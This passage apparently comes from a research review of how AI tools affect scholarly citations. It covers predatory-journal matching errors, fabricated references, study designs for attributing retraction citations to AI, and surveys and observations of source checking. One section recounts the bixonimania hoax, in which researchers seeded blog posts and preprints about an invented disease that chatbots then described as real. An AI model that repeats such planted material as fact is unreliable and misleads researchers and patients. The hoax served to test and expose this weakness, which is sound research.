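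All nine predatory lists match outlets by name, which can produce false matches because some fraudulent journals copy the name of a respected one. Four of the lists can also match by ISSN, a journal's standard identification number. Florath checked the 1,357 references that had an ISSN and had first received a strict predatory verdict. For 534 of them (39.4%), the ISSN didn't match the record behind the verdict. Removing the faulty matches and recalculating the verdicts reduced the number of strict predatory verdicts from 2,723 to 2,197.

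The 39.4% excludes 1,366 references with a strict verdict that Florath couldn't check because they had no ISSN, so it isn't an error rate for the whole study. Florath also inferred most of the mismatches, because in 488 cases the matched record had no ISSN and Florath found the reference's ISSN on a different record.

Misidentifying one journal can distort the result for an entire field. An Algerian government list includes the *Journal of Scientific Computing*, but the entry seems to refer to a fraudulent copy with a different ISSN. References to this journal make up 91% of the broad matches in mathematics and are the main reason 5.6% of mathematics papers appear to cite a predatory outlet under the broad measure, compared with 0.4% under the strict one.

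Florath rejects a single percentage because the result depends heavily on which lists are used. When the Algerian list was not counted as evidence, the other evidence supported a predatory verdict for only 20% of its matches, compared with 98% for the best-supported list. Leaving out one source at a time gave strict counts from 1,834 to 2,680, while adding three new sources raised the count to 6,478.

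Another 2.3 million references had no confident match. If 1% of those were to predatory outlets, the strict count would be 11 times as high. Even then, fewer than one in 200 of the references the software could assess would be to predatory outlets. The study covers mainly computer science, physics and mathematics, so the rate in medicine could be quite different.

Testers could use these rates as the baseline for an AI tool's over-representation ratio if they ran the tool's references through the same software. The rates can't show whether AI has changed them, because they cover only 2025. Citations to predatory journals were already rising before ChatGPT. Florath cites a study of one predatory publisher's health journals, which found that the number of articles citing those journals grew about tenfold between 2014 and 2022.

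### What fabricated references can and cannot measure

A fabricated reference is good evidence that the authors didn't open the source they cited, but it doesn't show how many real but weak papers an AI tool added to the same bibliography.

The number of real references that authors took from language models can't be estimated closely from the number of fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which language models fabricated between 20% and 91% of the references they generated. At those rates, if authors had kept every reference a model gave them, the 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 would have come with roughly 14,000 to 590,000 real ones. If 0.2% of those real references were to retracted papers, there would be about 30 to 1,200 citations of retracted work.

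Even the upper figure could be too low, because authors delete some of the fabricated references they notice, and AI tools that search can supply many real references with hardly any fabricated ones. But authors might have cited many of the same papers without AI.

Zhao and colleagues compared the real references in affected papers with the references in other papers from the same month and subfield that had equally long reference lists. The affected papers tended to cite more productive and more highly cited authors, which fits experiments in which language models favored well-known work. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They didn't match papers on the citing authors' experience in this comparison, and newcomers may cite famous names more often whether or not they use AI. They also didn't check whether the real references were retracted or came from predatory journals.

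### The problem of attributing a change to AI

No study seems to have compared how often authors cited retracted papers before and after language models spread, or in papers written with and without AI. Mohasel Arjomandi's baseline can't provide this comparison because its citation data are complete only up to September 2023, before the sharp rise in fabricated references. Cabanac and Weber-Boer's *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences* groups citations of already retracted papers by journal and publisher instead.

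*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that in 2024, 15.8% of retracted papers had a word associated with language models in the title or abstract, compared with 8.1% of other papers. These figures describe the retracted papers themselves, not the papers that cite them, and according to the study, the difference should not be treated as an effect of AI.

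A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because the number of retracted papers has grown so quickly. Mohasel Arjomandi counts 13,210 papers first retracted in 2023, more than in any earlier year. Even authors as careful as before would now have more retracted papers to cite by mistake.

If paper mills use language models to write their manuscripts, AI-assisted papers will cite more retracted work even when people choose every reference, because paper-mill papers often cite one another and many are retracted. Journals retracted 246 papers for reasons related to paper mills in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023. In a study that Mohasel Arjomandi cites, about 42% of 416 paper-mill papers retracted in 2022 cited another retracted paper or were cited by one.

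Mohasel Arjomandi found that papers citing retracted work were 8.8 times as likely as other papers to be retracted later. Comparing papers only within the same journal and year reduced the ratio to about three. A comparison of papers written with and without AI could similarly overstate the difference between them if it didn't account for the journal.

Papers that cite retracted work have a median of 51 references, compared with 34 for other papers. AI-assisted papers also tend to cite more references, so they have more chances to include a retracted one.

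Signs of AI in a paper's wording don't show how the researchers found their sources. A researcher may use a language model to correct their English but choose every reference by hand, or use an AI search tool but write every sentence themselves. A study that sorts papers by wording would misclassify both, which would hide part of any real effect of AI on which sources get cited.

### A design that could separate the causes

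Zhao's comparison of the real references in affected papers could be adapted to answer the question. Fabricated references would serve as a sign that a language model had supplied part of the bibliography, and researchers would then look for retracted papers among the rest. The study would have four steps:

1. Select papers published since 2024 that contain a fabricated reference, and leave out those with signs of paper-mill origin.
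2. Match each one with several papers from the same journal and year that have no fabricated references, a similar number of references and similarly experienced authors.
3. In both groups, count the references to papers that a journal had retracted at least a year before the citing paper appeared.
4. Repeat the comparison for papers from 2018 to 2022, using references that no database could match.

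The last step is needed because careless authors may cite more retracted papers with or without AI. Before language models spread, a reference that couldn't be found in the databases usually resulted from an ordinary mistake or a gap in their coverage. If papers with such references already cited more retracted work than the papers they were compared with, researchers could subtract that earlier difference from the later one to get a better estimate of AI's effect.

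About 0.5% of biomedical papers cite a paper retracted in an earlier year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the study would need about 4,700 papers in each of two equal groups. The 2,810 papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged would be too few, but applying Zhao's method to all of PubMed Central would probably find enough. The same design could count predatory journals if researchers checked every match by ISSN.

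The result would apply only to authors who leave fabricated references in their papers. Authors who use AI to find sources but remove the fabricated ones would be in the comparison group, which would make the effect look smaller. To include them, researchers would have to ask authors how they found each source, or assign AI search tools to authors at random before they start writing.

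## Whether researchers check the sources they are given

A weak source that an AI tool suggests does little harm if the researcher opens it, sees the problem and leaves it out. Surveys have asked researchers how often they check, and a few studies have recorded what people do when an AI system gives them an answer with references. The results are hard to compare because "checking" can mean anything from thinking an answer over to reading the cited paper.

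### What researchers say they do

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about how they handle references and kept 94 of the 97 responses. Of the 86 who answered a question about AI, 75 said they used AI tools for research.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Paste reference data without checking it | 39 of 94 (41%) |
| Cite papers suggested by AI without reading them | 13 of 75 AI users (17%) |
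| See invented references often or very often | 31 of 75 AI users (41%) |
| Do not check references thoroughly when reviewing | 23 of 30 reviewers (77%) |
| Have never suspected an invented reference in a submission | 24 of 30 reviewers (80%) |

The 17% matters most here, because authors usually have to read a paper to discover that it is off topic or badly done. With only 75 answers, the true share could be from about 10% to 27%. Respondents may also have underreported the habit, since 91% of them said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations.

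The 41% who paste reference data without checking it may still read the papers. Most respondents (73%) get the data from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and a mistake there could put the wrong year on a paper they know well.

The reviewers' answers depend on how they interpret "thoroughly". A reviewer who looks up the three references that matter most to a paper's argument and ignores the other 40 could honestly say they don't check thoroughly. Xu, Qiu and colleagues also report that 44% of respondents take no action when they find a suspicious reference, but "no action" here includes verifying the reference privately.

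The paper reports how many people responded but not how many the researchers invited, so the response rate is unknown. People who worry about invented references may have been more likely to respond. The discussion section states that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at higher rates than those who didn't. The survey results don't support this claim, because they cover only habits and opinions, not counts of invalid citations.

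Larger surveys are possible. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) collected 1,226 responses from verified published authors and kept 816. It covered how they used language models and what they thought of them, but it was done before deep research systems became common.

Reported rates of checking are much higher when the definition is broad. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), 93% to 100% of the computing students who used language models for an assignment said they had verified the output in at least one way. The most common method was "manual reasoning", which 71% to 82% chose. Thinking an answer through can reveal a bug, but it can't show whether a journal has retracted a plausible paper.

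### Invalid references in computing papers

Xu, Qiu and colleagues also looked for unchecked references in published papers. They used their own software, CiteVerifier, to check 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. CiteVerifier searched for each title in publication databases and then on the web, and flagged 2,530 references without a close match. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid. They could not trace 603 of them to any paper, and the other 136 cited a real paper with a substantially wrong title or other wrong details.

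The researchers found at least one invalid reference in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The yearly share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The rise is consistent with the spread of AI tools, but the researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. The rates from before ChatGPT also show that authors were already publishing unchecked references without AI.

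Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a paper on AugMix, a machine learning method, and the error had no obvious connection to language models. It probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, which returned that title. Authors who used the button didn't check the reference against the paper's first page, although they may have read the paper.

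### What researchers did under observation

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers use AI tools for their own work. Each participant spent 30 minutes on a task they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one, while thinking aloud over Zoom, and then took part in an interview. Most used ChatGPT-4o, and they didn't know in advance that the study was about checking.

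Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other research. This can be a sensible way to save effort, but a one-hour session can't show whether they checked later. Six also noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it didn't matter.

A successful check could make people less careful. One participant, who had received false quotations before, looked up a quotation in the source paper and found that its two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph. This satisfied the participant, who didn't check the next two quotations.

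Irrelevant sources were hard to recognise because the answers repeated the words of the question and listed papers with relevant-sounding titles. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance". At least three participants found that such papers didn't support the claims, and one said they wouldn't have known "until I really checked the paper".

Some checks also relied on poor signs of quality. One participant dismissed a paper because its journal, *Japanese Psychological Research*, didn't seem highly ranked. The same participant, who didn't want systematic reviews, opened the link to check another paper but rejected it because Consensus had wrongly labelled it as one.

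The strategies in the study include searching Google Scholar, looking up authors, opening papers and asking another AI model. Checking for retractions is not among them. With 16 people, the study is too small to give reliable rates, and the researcher's questions during the task may have prompted more checking than usual.

### Whether citations make readers trust an answer

Unchecked references are a bigger problem if their presence alone makes an answer seem reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 members of the public in March 2024. Each participant asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some of those with citations saw web pages that a Google search had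 found for the answer, while others saw pages taken from other people's questions.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, and participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust compared with no citations. But the main text directly compares random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55 when the citations were random, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

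The evidence that irrelevant citations raise trust is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, Sohn, Hong and Park report in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that earlier research found citations can raise trust, sometimes too much.

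In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, counted as checking, so the share of answers for which anyone read a source was probably lower. People who checked gave lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Participants had less reason to check than a researcher writing a paper, since they could ask anything and nothing depended on the answers.

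Records from a scientific tool would be better evidence of what researchers do. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes a public dataset of 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks from Asta, covering February to August 2025. When a user clicks a citation, Asta opens a card with supporting excerpts and a link to the paper.

The dataset averages about 1.7 interactions per query, whereas the Asta reports in Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa's audit had about 26 references each. Even if every interaction were a click on a different citation, users would open fewer than one in ten references on average. The comparison is rough because the dataset also covers Asta's paper-finding tool and includes only users who agreed to share their data.

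### The invented disease bixonimania

One hoax shows how a worthless paper can get past authors, reviewers and editors. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues invented bixonimania, a disease of sore eyes and darkened eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, they spread the idea in two blog posts and two preprints. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), appeared on 6 May under invented names.

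In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström described the signs that the work was fake:

- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser".
- The authors' university does not exist, and neither does its city.
- The methods section states that the paper and its 50 participants are made up.
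- The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

Someone who read only the abstract of *Bixonimania* would have missed most of these signs. The abstract describes a randomised trial in which one group received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. An attentive reader might have noticed that the stated wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red, which excludes blue, or that the title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".

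Chatbots soon presented the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested more likely causes, such as allergies. They suggested bixonimania after those were ruled out and the conversation turned to screens.

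Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax around Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that companies use to train language models. However, the April answers more likely came from live web search, because the second preprint was not yet online and new pages usually take months to reach a released model through training.

The answers remained inconsistent for two years. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* the disease was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later.

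On 27 November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Its discussion section called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. The reference list included the words "r-BS design".

This citation would probably have passed the usual automatic checks. The preprint existed, was on topic and roughly supported the sentence. A check for retractions would also have found nothing, because the preprint server didn't withdraw it until 10 April 2026.

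*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease" and says the editorial staff no longer had confidence in the accuracy or origin of the work. It doesn't identify the other two references, report a fault in the patient data or mention AI. The authors disagreed with the retraction.

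Smithsonian magazine takes the citations as a sign that scientists hadn't read the preprints. The *Cureus* authors almost certainly hadn't read the full text, but they could have read the abstract and believed it.

Osmanovic Thunström links the growth of fake references to reliance on AI but offers no evidence of how these authors found the preprint, so we can only infer that an AI tool gave them the reference. They could also have found it through an ordinary search for dark circles and blue light. The hoax had no comparison group, so it can't show how many researchers found the preprint and rejected it, or whether authors were any more careful before chatbots.

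Osmanovic Thunström also told Scientific American that the *Cureus* citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but the interview describes no test that separated the citation's effect from that of the blog posts and preprints.

### Aids to checking

Software can do part of this work. Of CiteVerifier's 2,530 flags, 71% were false alarms, and 16 people needed about a month to review them all. That is a lot for one research team, but there was only one flag for every 22 papers, so authors would have little extra work if conferences sent them the flags on their own papers. In the survey by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 70% strongly supported automatic checks at submission and 3% opposed them.

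CiteVerifier, like other checks that a paper exists, would accept a retracted trial or the bixonimania preprint. Students using the checklist recommended in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) could also accept such papers if they only look up each paper's DOI, the identifier that links to its publisher's record.

Kudelka tested search tools but not students using the checklist, so the checklist's benefit is unknown. Across 16 runs with four tools, ordinary-language prompts often returned too few papers, and the results overlapped little with a librarian's search. Boolean queries, which combine keywords with "and" and "or", produced more records that a user could check, but the lists still changed between runs. Even a user who checks every record on a list won't see the papers that the tool left out.

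Quoted passages beside the claims, like those on Asta's cards, could make it quicker to check whether a source supports a sentence. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed some participants search a paper for the model's wording and fail to find it because the model had paraphrased. An exact passage would avoid this problem if code copied it from the source. But a passage chosen to support a claim will seldom cast doubt on it. For bixonimania, a tool would probably have quoted the abstract, not the statement in the methods section that the paper was made up.

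Tools for checking answers also help only if people use them. Gemini had a function for double-checking its answers, but neither of the two participants who used Gemini tried it.

The value of checking by hand depends on how common each fault is. The table is based on rates from the audits and retraction data described earlier, and on an assumed three minutes to open and skim a source.

| Fault | Share of citations | Citations to check per fault found | Time per fault found |
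|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | 13% to 48% | 2 to 8 | 6 to 23 minutes |
| Does not support the sentence | 17% to 37% | 3 to 6 | 8 to 18 minutes |
| Retracted | 0.2% | 500 | 25 hours |

A researcher who opens every source will soon find one that is irrelevant or doesn't support the claim it is cited for, which gives them a reason to keep checking. But they could work for days without finding a retracted paper, so looking for retractions by hand will seem pointless to most people, even though a single retracted trial can change a conclusion. Using a program to check a whole reference list against the Retraction Watch database takes almost no effort, so researchers can spend their time judging whether the papers are relevant and sound.
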